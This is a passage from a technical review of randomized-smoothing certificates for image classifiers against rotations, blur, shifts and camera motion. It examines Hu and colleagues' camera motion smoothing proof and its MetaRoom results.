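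The strength of the guarantee depends on how one finds E. Ignoring the error needs the least computation, but gives a heuristic defence without any certificate. This defence still helped in tests. When Fischer and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees on each CIFAR-10 picture and kept the most damaging, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, while the smoothed version's accuracy was 85%.

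A distributional guarantee uses a bound E computed in advance. One version estimates an E that holds for nearly all pictures like those in the training set, so a certificate for a new picture fails if that picture is an exception. Another version computes E separately for each test picture. This gives tighter bounds and a certified accuracy that should hold on average for similar pictures, but it does not provide a certificate for a picture that arrives later.

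When a robot is in use, only the observed picture is available, and it may already be rotated. The guarantee must therefore show that the unrotated picture would get the same label. For an additive transformation, a large enough certificate around the rotated picture shows this, because rotating it back gives the original. With interpolation, rotating back no longer recovers the original exactly, so this argument fails. The individual guarantee solves this problem by calculating, for each pixel, an interval that contains its value in every original that could have led to the observed picture. The bound E must then hold for all those originals. Fischer and colleagues report results for this method only on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. When an attacker rotated the digits by up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier labelled 82% correctly and certified 81%. For shifts of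 up to one pixel, the figures were 75% and 59%.

After fixing a bug in their program, Fischer and colleagues reported certified accuracy over 30 degrees of rotation of 85% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10, using one bound for each whole dataset. On ImageNet, they used a separate bound for each image and reported 16%, but to save time they checked only ten random rotations per sample instead of all of them. These certificates therefore hold against random rotations but not against the worst one.

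### Covering the range of angles with balls

Li and colleagues handled rotation differently and obtained certificates on ImageNet that hold for the worst angle. They rotate the picture to many evenly spaced angles and compute an ordinary pixel certificate at each one, without adding noise to the angle. Each certificate covers a ball of images around the rotated picture. If every picture between two neighbouring angles lies inside the ball around one of them, the balls cover the whole path and the label cannot change anywhere in the range. Hu and colleagues (2024) later divided ranges of camera motion in a similar way.

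The proof needs an upper bound M on the distance from any rotated picture to the nearest sampled one, and M must be smaller than the smallest certified radius. Li and colleagues measure the distance at a few angles between each pair of neighbouring samples. The distance might peak between those angles, so they bound it there using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the squared distance can change per degree. This constant depends on the picture, because pixels far from the centre move faster and pixels in areas of high contrast change colour more.

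The finer measurements compare pictures without running the network. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the method used 556 angles for certification and 200 finer ones in each gap, so the smoothed classifier ran at 556 angles instead of about 111,000. Calculating M took less than two seconds. Running the network still took a lot of computation, and a full certificate took between 200 and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet picture.

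The table gives the results of Li and colleagues on 500 ImageNet pictures. The last column shows how an ordinary network did under the strongest attack they tried.

| Transformation | Noise on | Benign accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | brightness and contrast | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared width up to 36 | blur | 59.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
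| Shift, up to 100 pixels | shift | 72.6% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | pixels | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | pixels | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

These were the first substantial certificates of this kind on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 63.6% of images over 30 degrees of rotation, compared with 10.6% for DeepG, a deterministic method.

Additivity makes a large difference to accuracy in practice. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% of the unperturbed pictures correctly. Noise on brightness or shifts lowered this by only about two points, while the pixel noise needed for rotation lowered it by 28. Less pixel noise gave better benign accuracy (55.6%), but the balls were too small to cover the path, and certified accuracy fell to 9.8%. More pixel noise lowered both benign and certified accuracy. Noise on a parameter can also be too weak. With a standard deviation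 σ of 20 pixels, certified accuracy for shifts of up to 100 pixels was zero, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples certifies only 3.8σ, or 76 pixels.

In the tests, certification added little or no robustness to rotation and scaling. Under attack, the smoothed classifier scored 37.8% for rotation, about the same as the ordinary network, and 36.4% for scaling, 13 points below the ordinary network. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak an attack to do much damage, while certification lowers accuracy even without an attack. Someone who expects only small rotations and doesn't need a proof would lose nothing by keeping the ordinary network.

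### Wider classes of transformation

Some changes to a picture have no convenient formula, such as the blur from zooming during an exposure. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the change. This surrogate encodes the picture and the parameter separately, adds the two codes and turns the sum back into a picture. The smoothed classifier uses random parameters with standard deviation σ₁ and also adds noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the sum of the codes. The certified radius is

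R = (1/2M) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where M = √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

D measures how far the imitated transformation is from being resolvable, in the worst case over the permitted range. If D is zero, M equals 1/σ₁ and the usual formula gives the radius. A larger D shrinks the radius, but the noise on the codes limits how much.

Hao and colleagues certified 44.6% of CIFAR-10 images against zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation, neither of which earlier methods could handle. For rotations of up to 10 degrees they certified 65.6%, while TSS, which uses an error bound specific to rotation, certified 70.6%. Strictly, their certificate applies only to the surrogate network. A further theorem reduces the certified radius in proportion to the surrogate's error, so the guarantee for the real transformation is only as good as the bound on that error, which is harder to establish for a trained network than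 for a formula.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov et al., 2023) still requires resolvable transformations but allows any combination of them. It calculates how fast the smoothed probability of the correct class could fall as the parameters change, assuming the worst base classifier consistent with the current probability. Adding up this worst-case rate along a curve from no change to a chosen combination of parameters shows whether the probability could drop to one half. If it could not, the certificate covers every point on the curve. The certified region need not be a ball or an ellipsoid.

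On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 49% of images against shifts of up to 56 pixels on each axis, compared with 28% for TSS and 45% for GSmooth. For the same shifts combined with brightness changes of up to 20%, they certified 46% and TSS certified 2%. They certified only 6% when they combined shifts of up to 15 pixels with changes in both brightness and contrast, because the correct class often received less than half of the votes. They calculate the slope numerically, which adds a small error, and they say the method does not cover non-resolvable transformations, which include rotation with interpolation.

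### Learning the directions of change from data

All these methods require someone to specify the transformation in advance. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, instead use other images to estimate how an image is likely to vary. For each input x, they find its 500 nearest neighbours in a dataset and calculate the directions in which these differ. They add smoothing noise only along those directions, with more noise where the neighbours vary more. Rescaling each direction by the neighbours' spread along it turns this into ordinary Gaussian noise, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies in the rescaled space. In the original space, the certified ball becomes an ellipsoid.

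The main test was whether a network could tell if a face in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, was smiling. At σ = 1, certified accuracy on 100 pictures was 86%, against 45% for ordinary pixel noise, which left the classifier answering only "no smile". But the same σ means very different amounts of noise, with a typical length of 388 for ordinary noise and 60 for the new method, so Niazi and colleagues also tested noise of equal length. Accuracy was 47% when this noise was spread over all pixels and 82% when it was spread evenly over the directions from the neighbours. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing the directions, and scaling them added four pictures out of 100. The certified radii of the two methods are not comparable, since they are measured in different spaces.

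The guarantee covers only images inside the estimated ellipsoid, which extends only in the directions that the neighbours span. Even a faint change to a single pixel will usually produce an image outside it. The certificate also assumes that the noise keeps the shape computed for x. If a robot received another image from inside the ellipsoid, it would compute different noise from that image's own neighbours, and the certificate does not guarantee that the resulting classifier would make the same prediction as at x.

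The method also assumes that L2 distance is meaningful between similar pictures. Niazi and colleagues consider this assumption more natural for aligned portraits than for raw photographs, and they leave objects that shift across the pixel grid as a problem for further research. A moving camera causes such shifts. Averaging two pictures of an orange, taken with the orange 20 pixels apart, gives a picture with two faint oranges, which no camera would record. An ellipsoid built from such neighbours may contain many of these double images and miss the real views in between.

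### What a single picture leaves out

Methods that start from a named transformation calculate the changed image from the original image and a parameter, which is not enough information when the camera changes position. For example, a camera facing the MetaRoom scene and the same camera facing a large, perfect photograph of it can be placed so that both produce the same image x. If the camera then moves 5 cm sideways, the orange and the wall shift together in the photograph, but in the room the orange shifts by seven pixels and the wall behind it by about three, because of parallax. The two new images differ although x and the camera motion α are the same, so no function φ(x, α) can be right for both. A surrogate network like that of Hao and colleagues has the same inputs, so it cannot determine which scene produced x.

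Parallax also changes which surfaces are visible. As the orange moves against the wall, it hides about four columns of wall on one side (occlusion) and uncovers about four on the other. The image x does not contain the colours of the uncovered strip, so interpolation cannot supply them, and a bound on interpolation error does not account for them. The neighbours that Niazi and colleagues use could show the strip only if the dataset contained views from the side.

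Rotating the camera is easier to handle than moving it, because the change in the image does not depend on scene depth. Roll is equivalent to rotating the flat image, except at the corners. Pitch and yaw bring new parts of the scene into the frame, and one degree of yaw adds about seven new columns of pixels to a 160-column MetaRoom image.

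## Camera motion smoothing: the theorem and its premises

A 3D map of a scene determines what a moved camera would see, which a photograph alone does not. Hu and colleagues (2022) assume such a map is available, compute the view from any camera pose, and smooth the classifier over random poses instead of random angles or shifts of a flat picture. Their method, camera motion smoothing, uses the same formula as for pixel noise to give a certified radius in metres or degrees.

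The formula is sound for motion along or about a single axis. For a turn combined with a shift, the published proof has a gap, which an extra condition on the noise can close.

### The moved image and the smoothed classifier

Let V be the coloured point cloud, with coordinates measured from the camera's original pose, and let α be a camera motion consisting of a turn R and a displacement t. Let O(V, α) be the image that the projection program computes from V after this motion. The original picture is x = O(V, 0), and the moved picture is

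φ(x, α) = O(V, α).

The notation φ(x, α) is shorthand for the view, after the motion α, of the scene that x shows. In the earlier work on rotation and blur, φ is a function of the image x, but here x does not appear on the right-hand side.

The smoothed classifier g draws random camera motions ε from a Gaussian distribution centred on the current pose, renders the scene after each one, runs the base classifier f on every rendered image and returns the most frequent class. Each axis has its own standard deviation σ. Hu and colleagues chose 0.1 m for forward and backward motion, 0.05 m for sideways and vertical motion, 7° for roll, and 2.5° for pitch and yaw. Their simulated experiments used one axis at a time. (Formally, g averages the network's class scores, while the certification procedure counts its answers. The theorem covers both.)

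### Two motions make one

As with flat pictures, each image in the vote on a perturbed input has been changed twice, first by the camera motion α and then by a random motion ε. The proof therefore needs a rule for combining two motions.

Take a point at P₀ relative to the original camera. Let P₁ be its coordinates after the first motion (R₁, t₁) and P₂ its coordinates after the second (R₂, t₂). Then

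P₀ = R₁P₁ + t₁  and  P₁ = R₂P₂ + t₂.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

P₀ = R₁R₂P₂ + (R₁t₂ + t₁).

The two motions therefore equal a single motion with rotation R₁R₂ and displacement R₁t₂ + t₁. Hu and colleagues write this composition lemma as φ(O(V, α₁), α₂) = O(V, γ_α₁(α₂)), where γ_α₁(α₂) is the combined motion.

The lemma holds for every pixel, even though projection rounds positions and discards hidden points, because the program does both only at the end. It uses the coordinates P₂, which are the same whether the camera arrived in one motion or two. Camera motion is exactly resolvable, in the terms of Li and colleagues. It avoids the interpolation error of rotating a flat picture because the program renders the second view from the point cloud, not from the first view.

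### The theorem and the single-axis corollary

The theorem concerns rotation about one axis that the user fixes in advance, such as the vertical, together with any translation. Such a motion is described by an angle θ and the displacements t_x, t_y and t_z. Hu and colleagues state that these four numbers add when one motion follows another, so that γ_α₁(α₂) = α₁ + α₂.

If they do add, moving the camera by α shifts the whole cloud of random poses by α without changing its shape. The argument for additive transformations then applies, after dividing each number by its own σ. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every motion that satisfies

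√((θ/σ_θ)² + (t_x/σ_x)² + (t_y/σ_y)² + (t_z/σ_z)²) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here pA and pB bound the vote shares as before, and the certified motions fill an ellipsoid.

For motion along or about one axis i, only one term under the root remains. This gives the corollary that all the experiments use: the answer stays the same as long as

|α_i| < (σ_i/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Six single-axis certificates do not together certify robustness to general camera motion, even though every camera motion is a composition of single-axis motions, as Hu and colleagues remark when introducing the corollary. Suppose an image has certificates for 5 cm of sideways motion and 2.5° of yaw, and the camera moves 3 cm sideways and yaws by 1.5°. The sideways certificate covers the 3 cm shift, but the yaw certificate covers only turns at the original position. The two certificates also belong to different classifiers,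 one smoothed over sideways shifts and the other over turns.

### Certifying one image

The certification procedure follows that of Cohen and colleagues but uses camera motions instead of pixel noise. It runs as follows for one image and one axis.

1. Choose σ in metres or degrees.
2. Draw 100 random motions along the axis, project the point cloud at each pose and run f on the images. The most frequent class is the candidate A.
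3. Draw 1,000 new motions, project and classify again, and count how many images f labels A.
4. From this count, calculate a lower bound on pA that holds with 99% confidence.
5. If the bound is above one half, report class A with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Suppose the object is a rubber duck, the axis is the line of sight and σ is 0.1 m. In step 2, f classifies 92 of the 100 images as "duck", so "duck" is the candidate. In step 3, it classifies 900 of the 1,000 images as "duck". The lower bound on pA is 0.876, because if the true probability were 0.876, a count of 900 or more would occur only 1% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.876) is 1.15, so the radius is 0.1 m × 1.15 = 0.115 m. With 99% confidence, the smoothed classifier classifies the image as "duck" from every camera position up to 11.5 cm in front of or behind the original.

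The same count would certify 5.8 cm of sideways motion with σ = 0.05 m, or 2.9° of yaw with σ = 2.5°. In their main comparison, Hu and colleagues counted an image as certified if its radius was at least σ. This requires a lower bound of 0.841, or about 870 votes out of 1,000. Certifying the duck to 0.1 m with σ = 0.05 m would take about 988 votes, although the sampled views would be closer to the original and probably easier to classify.

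Each certificate takes 1,100 projections of the point cloud and 1,100 passes through the network. The 120 test images therefore take 132,000 projections per axis and per classifier. Hu and colleagues (2024) say they developed a different method because of this amount of computation and the need for a complete point cloud.

### What the robot must have

The certificate guarantees that g predicts the same class at the moved pose as at the original one. To compute g at the moved pose, a robot needs views from around its camera's new position.

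A robot with a map could render them if it also knows the camera's pose. But if it knows both exactly, it hardly needs smoothing, because it could classify the view rendered from the original pose, and camera motion would never affect the answer. The photograph also plays no direct part in the vote, because every image that f classifies comes from the point cloud. The robot will therefore keep answering "duck" even if somebody replaces the duck with an orange after the mapping.

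Smoothing becomes more useful when the robot has only a rough estimate of its pose, perhaps from matching the photograph to the map. An error in the estimate has the same effect as a camera motion, because the classifier votes over views around the wrong pose. The certified radius therefore indicates how accurate the estimate has to be, at least for errors along the certified axis.

A robot that can move its camera can do the smoothing without the map or the pose. It makes small random movements from the camera's current position, takes a picture after each one and counts the classifier's answers. The majority answer stays the same if the mounting has slipped by an unknown amount within the certified radius. In their experiment on a real robot arm, Hu and colleagues used 10 random motions per prediction, with a σ of 0.625 cm or 1.25°, and did not compute certificates. Ten pictures are too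 few for a useful certificate, because even a unanimous vote would certify a radius of only about 2 mm at 99% confidence. The full 1,100 pictures would take 18 minutes at one per second, and a camera bolted to a car cannot make the movements.

The certificate guarantees less for a robot that passes each photograph to the network only once. After a shift of d, class A keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) of the vote. For the duck, this is at least 74% after a shift of 5 cm. So if the camera's mounting moves 5 cm closer and the camera sways around its new position with a standard deviation of 10 cm along the line of sight, the network will classify at least 74% of the views correctly, but it may still be wrong about the view from exactly 5 cm closer.

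### A static and fully mapped scene

The composition lemma uses the same point cloud V before and after the camera moves, so it assumes that nothing else moves. Random disturbances that are equally likely at every pose, such as a flickering lamp, only change the vote shares. But after a lasting change to the scene, such as someone pushing the duck 2 cm across the table, the views no longer match those used to compute the certificate, so the robot needs a new certificate.

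Mapping a scene takes a lot of work even in simulation. The point cloud for each MetaRoom scene covers the whole room with points 2.5 mm apart. Hu and colleagues (2022) describe scanning the object, walls, floor and ceiling separately, with the camera circling in steps of 10° of yaw and 5° of pitch at three roll angles. Every combination of these angles would give about 1,200 views per scan. They acknowledge that such a map may be hard to obtain for a real environment.

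The map also has to extend beyond the range of motion that the user wants to certify. When σ equals the radius, as in Hu and colleagues' main comparison, about a third of the random poses fall outside the radius. To save time, they projected local clouds built from views within the radius. A camera 10 cm to the side can see a strip of wall behind the object that is hidden from every position within 5 cm. The local cloud may have no points there, and the definition of O(V, α) gives no colour to a pixel where no point lands.

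The proof allows for reflections, because the lemma requires only that the picture dep
depends on nothing except the scene and the camera's pose, which is true even of a mirror. However, a map made from a coloured point cloud cannot represent a mirror. The surfaces of the simulated room are unreflective, but the 20 objects include a wine glass and a carafe, on which a real camera would see highlights that shift as it moves. A robot that votes over real pictures can have shiny objects in view without violating the premise.

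### Rendered images and real ones

The same reasoning applies to the program's simplified rendering. The lemma would also hold for a more realistic renderer or for a real lens and sensor. But pA, the share of images that the network labels correctly, depends on the renderer. If real photographs are harder for the network to classify than rendered ones, the true share is lower and the reported radius is too large.

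According to the method's code page, *camera motion smoothing*, the training images come directly from Webots, a robot simulator, while the certification images come from projected point clouds, which makes the comparison between empirical and certified robustness fair. Both robustness figures therefore describe projected images, and the network was trained and tested on different kinds of images. This mismatch probably made the test harder, so it does not suggest that the published certificates are inflated. But a certificate from projected images does not carry over to a real camera without a check that the vote shares agree.

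The projected images may also be coarser than the original map suggests. Hu and colleagues thinned the clouds before projecting them and list the resulting density as about 13.5 mm. If that is the distance between neighbouring points, it is nearly twice the 7 mm that one pixel covers at the object. Some of the object's pixels would then receive no point, or would show the wall through a gap in the object. The certificates remain valid for these images, since the same thinned cloud produces every view, but a real camera's images would not have these gaps.

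### When a turn and a shift do not add

The remaining premise is that the parameters add. By the composition lemma, the combined displacement is R₁t₂ + t₁, which equals t₁ + t₂ only if the rotation R₁ leaves t₂ unchanged. The proof in the appendix derives the correct expression, but its later claim that the parameters add whenever the rotation axis is fixed is true of the angles and not, in general, of the displacements.

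Suppose the camera yaws 7° to the right and then moves 0.1 m to its own right. Because it has turned, its right now points slightly backwards. Relative to the original camera, the displacement is

- sideways: 0.1 m × cos 7° = 0.0993 m
- in depth: −0.1 m × sin 7° = −0.0122 m.

Simple addition gives 0.1 m sideways and no change in depth, which is wrong by less than a millimetre sideways and by 1.2 cm in depth. With the object 2.8 m away, the depth error changes its width in the image by less than a tenth of a pixel, so it would rarely affect a network in MetaRoom. But a proof has to cover every network, and it is no longer clear that the formula holds for all of them.

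In a certificate, the perturbation first shifts and turns the camera, and the classifier then draws random displacements along the turned camera's axes. With a σ of 5 cm sideways and 10 cm in depth, the sampled camera positions, seen from above, form an oval cloud whose long side lies along the line of sight. When the camera yaws by 7°, the oval turns with it. The new cloud is therefore rotated as well as shifted, whereas the theorem assumes that it is only shifted.

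If σ is the same sideways and in depth, the cloud is round when seen from above, and turning it leaves its shape unchanged. The new cloud is then an exact shifted copy of the old one, the angles still add, and the combined formula holds. The theorem therefore needs the extra condition that σ is equal in the two directions perpendicular to the rotation axis.

Without that condition, the formula can give a false certificate. In an artificial example, σ is 7° for yaw, 100 mm sideways and 1 mm in depth, and the network outputs "duck" only when the camera is within 3 mm of its original depth. At the original pose, 99.7% of the random views are labelled "duck", and the formula certifies every yaw up to 19°. After a yaw of 7°, the large sideways displacements also move the camera backwards and forwards, with a standard deviation of 12 mm. Only 19% of the views are then labelled "duck", so the smoothed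 classifier's output changes well inside the certified range.

The table shows where the formula holds.

| Motion | What happens to the parameters | Does the formula hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only, along any axes | displacements add | yes, for any σ |
| Rotation about one fixed axis only | angles add | yes, for any σ |
| Rotation with a shift along the same axis, such as yaw with vertical motion | both add, because the turn does not affect the shift | yes, for any σ |
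| Rotation with a shift across the axis, such as yaw with sideways motion | angles add, displacements do not | only if σ is equal in the two directions across the axis |
| Rotation about changing axes | neither adds in general | no |

The single-axis corollary falls under the first two rows, so this gap does not affect any of the published certificates.

A program with access to the camera's orientation can also avoid the problem by drawing its random displacements along axes fixed in the room. Turning the camera then doesn't change the directions of the displacements, so they add for any σ.

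A single parameter can sometimes describe both a turn and a shift. If a camera sits at the end of a 10 cm bracket hinged at its base, a 5° bend turns the camera by 5° and moves it by 9 mm. Substituting the hinge's position into the composition rule shows that two successive bends at the same hinge equal one bend by the sum of their angles. A classifier that smooths over the bend angle therefore gets an exact certificate for this combined motion, in degrees, from the same formula as the corollary.

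The appendix has a smaller fault in its treatment of rotation. It describes a rotation about a fixed axis by three numbers, although one angle is enough, and then uses a matrix to reduce the three to one. The matrix contains divisions by two components of the axis, so it is undefined for pure pitch, yaw or roll, where at least one of those components is zero. A sign error also keeps the matrix from producing the zeros that the proof needs. The proof does not need the matrix if it uses the angle from the start, so this fault does not invalidate the corollary either.

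These objections come from checking the algebra of the published proof, and no correction or reply seems to have appeared. The conference's page for Hu and colleagues (2022), the code page, and the project's page for its data, *MetaRoom Dataset*, list no correction. Hu and colleagues (2024) describe the original certificate as tight and say they focus on single-axis motion to be consistent with it. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) cites the method as certified robustness without questioning it. The one criticism from within the original group is on a different point. In *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and Zhao (2023) argue that probabilistic guarantees are not enough where safety is critical, because some of the certificates may be false.

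### Rotations about more than one axis

When the rotation axis can vary, even the angles no longer add. If a camera pitches by 10° and then yaws by 10°, adding the two rotations as vectors gives a turn of 14.1° about an axis halfway between the pitch and yaw axes, with no roll. The actual rotation includes about 0.9° of roll, enough to move the left and right edges of a MetaRoom picture by more than a pixel. Yawing first produces the same amount of roll in the opposite direction.

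Hu and colleagues (2022) note that the composition lemma still holds in this case, since one can always multiply the two rotation matrices. But multiplying a Gaussian distribution of random rotations by a fixed rotation does not, in general, give a shifted Gaussian, so the simple radius formula no longer applies. A certificate would need Li and colleagues' more general theorem for non-additive transformations, and Hu and colleagues do not derive a radius for this case.

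In *TPC*, Chu, Li and Li (2022) met the same difficulty with classifiers that take point clouds instead of images. They considered the distribution of combined rotations too complicated to use, so they added Gaussian noise to the points' coordinates instead of drawing random rotations. They then covered the range of rotations with certificates computed on a grid, as Li and colleagues had done for rotations of 2D images.

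The results reflect this drawback. With clouds of 64 points from ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects in 40 categories, Chu and colleagues certified 84.2% of objects for rotations of up to 20° about one fixed axis. For rotations about any axis, they certified 69.2% up to 10° and 55.5% up to 15°. Part of the drop occurs because the task is harder, as rotations about any axis can put the object in many more orientations.

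A grid also grows quickly with the number of parameters. A rotation about an arbitrary axis has three parameters, and an arbitrary camera motion has six. With 100 steps per parameter, a grid over rotations has a million entries, and a grid over all camera motions has a trillion.

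## How certified accuracy falls as the motion range grows

For motion along or about a single axis, camera motion smoothing converts a vote share into a radius in metres or degrees. The size of these radii in practice depends on how often a network recognises an object from a slightly different place, which can only be measured by experiment. Hu and colleagues (2022) ran most of their experiments in the simulated MetaRoom environment.

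### The MetaRoom experiments

The room has walls 6 m long and 3.7 m high, with a door, a window, closets, pictures and a clock. (The main text of the paper describes a room 3 m square, which is too small for a camera 2.8 m from the centre.) Some of the 20 objects are easy to confuse, such as the honey jar and the jam jar, or the two kinds of telephone.

The 120 test images show each object from six evenly spaced directions, with the camera tilted by 10 degrees. The 500 training poses, presumably 25 per object, are spread over a hemisphere around the table at distances of 2.3 to 2.9 m, with up to 60 degrees of roll. Their angles differ from those of every test pose by at least 15 degrees, so the network has to recognise the objects from new directions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a MetaRoom benchmark, though with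 motions as small as 0.01 mm.

The base classifiers were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have 18 and 50 layers. Hu and colleagues trained them from random starting values, with and without motion augmentation, and note that better tuning could improve the results. Augmentation was specific to each axis, so each row of the table below comes from different networks.

The table gives results in per cent for smoothed classifiers with motion augmentation. "Unmoved" is benign accuracy, "100 poses" is empirical robust accuracy over 100 poses, and "certified" is certified accuracy for the whole range. Each certificate uses 1,000 random motions at 99% confidence, and σ equals the limit of the range on every axis.

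| Motion and range | ResNet-18 unmoved | 100 poses | Certified | ResNet-50 unmoved | 100 poses | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards, 0.1 m | 84.2 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Sideways, 5 cm | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Up or down, 5 cm | 89.2 | 84.2 | 81.7 | 94.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
| Roll, 7° | 95.8 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 88.3 |
| Pitch, 2.5° | 95.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
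| Yaw, 2.5° | 92.5 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.7 |

Across all twelve classifiers, only 38 of 1,440 results passed the test at all 100 poses but had no certificate, and 11 of these came from one classifier, the ResNet-50 for sideways motion. Certifying an image took 1,100 passes through the network, while testing it at 100 poses took 10,000, because each prediction of the smoothed classifier used 100 random motions.

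### How precise the figures are

The test set has 120 images, so each image accounts for 0.8 percentage points of certified accuracy. Certified accuracy for forward and backward motion is 81.7%, or 98 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 88%. For roll, 106 images are certified, which gives an interval of 81% to 93%. The intervals overlap, so the table is weak evidence that roll is easier to certify.

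These intervals treat the 120 images as independent, but the images show only 20 objects, each from six sides. A network that mistakes the wine glass for the carafe from one side may well do so from the other five. If the six results for each object were always the same, there would be only 20 independent results, and the intervals would be about two and a half times as wide.

Chance in training adds to the uncertainty. Before smoothing, the six ResNet-18 networks trained without augmentation range from 80.0% to 91.7% accuracy on unmoved images, and the ResNet-50 networks range from 70.8% to 81.7%. Accuracy should be about equal within each group, because training without augmentation does not depend on the axis. Hu and colleagues' code page offers a separate dataset for each axis, so the networks probably differ in their training images as well as their starting values. The test images may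 also differ slightly, because they come from a separate point cloud for each axis. A ten-point gap between two axes in the main table therefore need not be due to the motion.

### The radius demanded

The number of images that receive a certificate depends on the required radius, the smoothing width σ and the training of the base classifier. Under the formula, a radius of one σ requires a lower bound of 0.84 on the vote share, or about 870 of 1,000 votes. A radius of 1.5σ requires about 950 votes, and 2σ requires 988. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 2.6σ.

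Certified accuracy must drop to zero at this limit, which corresponds to 26 cm along the line of sight, 13 cm sideways or vertically, 18 degrees of roll, and 6.5 degrees of pitch or yaw. The last part of the drop can be steep, since only 12 votes separate a radius of 2σ from the maximum radius.

Before the limit, certified accuracy falls at different rates for different motions. Hu and colleagues report that with augmentation, it stays high up to about 2σ for forward motion (20 cm) and yaw (5 degrees), but drops quickly beyond σ for vertical motion and pitch. Without augmentation, it starts lower and falls slowly.

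More samples would raise the limit, but at a growing cost. At 99% confidence, a radius of 3σ requires about 3,400 unanimous votes, and 4σ requires about 145,000. For images with less than perfect votes, extra samples bring little. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, approximate the average radius from n samples as

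R ≈ σ · Φ⁻¹(pA − z · √(pA(1 − pA)/n)),

where z is 2.33 for 99% confidence. If pA is 0.9, the radius is 1.27σ with 100,000 samples, 1.16σ with 1,000 and about 0.95σ with 100. In their experiments with pixel noise, using 10 or 100 times fewer samples commonly reduced the radius by about 20%.

The main table records only whether each image reaches a radius of σ, and clear cases need far fewer than 1,000 votes. If a class's true share of the votes were below 0.84, 27 votes in a row for it would occur less than 1% of the time, so 27 unanimous votes are enough. But someone who keeps sampling until the count looks good loses the 99% confidence, because each look adds another chance of error. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often one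 checks them. Sampling can then stop as soon as the answer is clear.

*RRISE* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a second network that predicts the vote shares. It calibrates these predictions once to obtain radii that are guaranteed to hold with high probability. These methods were developed for pixel noise. Using fewer samples would help even more with camera motion, because every sample also requires a new view of the scene.

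### The smoothing width

A larger σ reduces the number of votes needed for a given radius, but it also moves the sampled views further from the original pose, where the network is more likely to be wrong. To see how these effects combine, suppose a network labels an object correctly from every position up to 10 cm to either side and incorrectly from anywhere beyond. The table shows the radius smoothing would certify for different values of σ.

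| σ | Views labelled correctly | Radius with unlimited samples | Radius with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 99.99% | 9.6 cm | 6.5 cm |
| 5 cm | 95.4% | 8.5 cm | 7.6 cm |
| 10 cm | 68.3% | 4.8 cm | 3.8 cm |
| 15 cm | 49.5% | none | none |

With unlimited samples, the smallest σ gives the largest certified radius. With 1,000 samples, the radius cannot exceed 2.6σ, so a small σ can certify only a small radius. The best σ is then about 4 cm, which certifies a radius of about 8 cm. At a σ of 15 cm, the same network misclassifies more than half of the views, so the classifier can no longer certify the correct label.

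The MetaRoom results do not show this effect, because Hu and colleagues tried only one σ per axis and set the range in the table equal to it. A different σ might certify more images over the same range. For the ResNet-50 with sideways motion, which certified 70.8% over 5 cm, a σ of 4 cm would require about 920 votes instead of 870, but the views would be closer to the original. Whether that would help depends on the camera positions at which the classifier is wrong, which cannot be determined from the published figures.

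With pixel noise, Cohen and colleagues had to give up accuracy to certify larger radii. Certifying larger camera motions probably also lowers accuracy, but by a different amount, because the noisy samples are ordinary pictures. Adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to each of an image's 43,200 values moves the image about 208σ from the original, and almost no samples land close to it. With noise on a single motion parameter, 38% of samples fall within half a σ of the original pose.

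### Training on moved views

This difference also explains why a network can be certified against camera motion without special training. Cohen and colleagues had to train on noisy images because natural images and noisy ones hardly overlap. Even without augmentation, a MetaRoom network is trained on clean pictures of the objects from many directions, and it certified between 50.8% and 79.2% of the test images.

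Motion augmentation samples training poses from the same distribution as the smoothing, so the network trains on the kind of views it later classifies for the vote. The table compares certified accuracy (in per cent) with and without motion augmentation, over the same ranges as before.

| Motion | ResNet-18 without | ResNet-18 with | ResNet-50 without | ResNet-50 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | 79.2 | 81.7 | 55.8 | 81.7 |
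| Sideways | 70.0 | 83.3 | 50.8 | 70.8 |
| Up or down | 76.7 | 81.7 | 68.3 | 89.2 |
| Roll | 60.8 | 88.3 | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Pitch | 63.3 | 86.7 | 56.7 | 86.7 |
| Yaw | 70.8 | 91.7 | 71.7 | 96.7 |

Augmentation raised certified accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 15 points for ResNet-18 and 24 for ResNet-50. The largest gain was for ResNet-50 under pitch, from 56.7% to 86.7%, or 36 more images certified. Gains this large on every axis for ResNet-50 are hard to attribute to chance in training.

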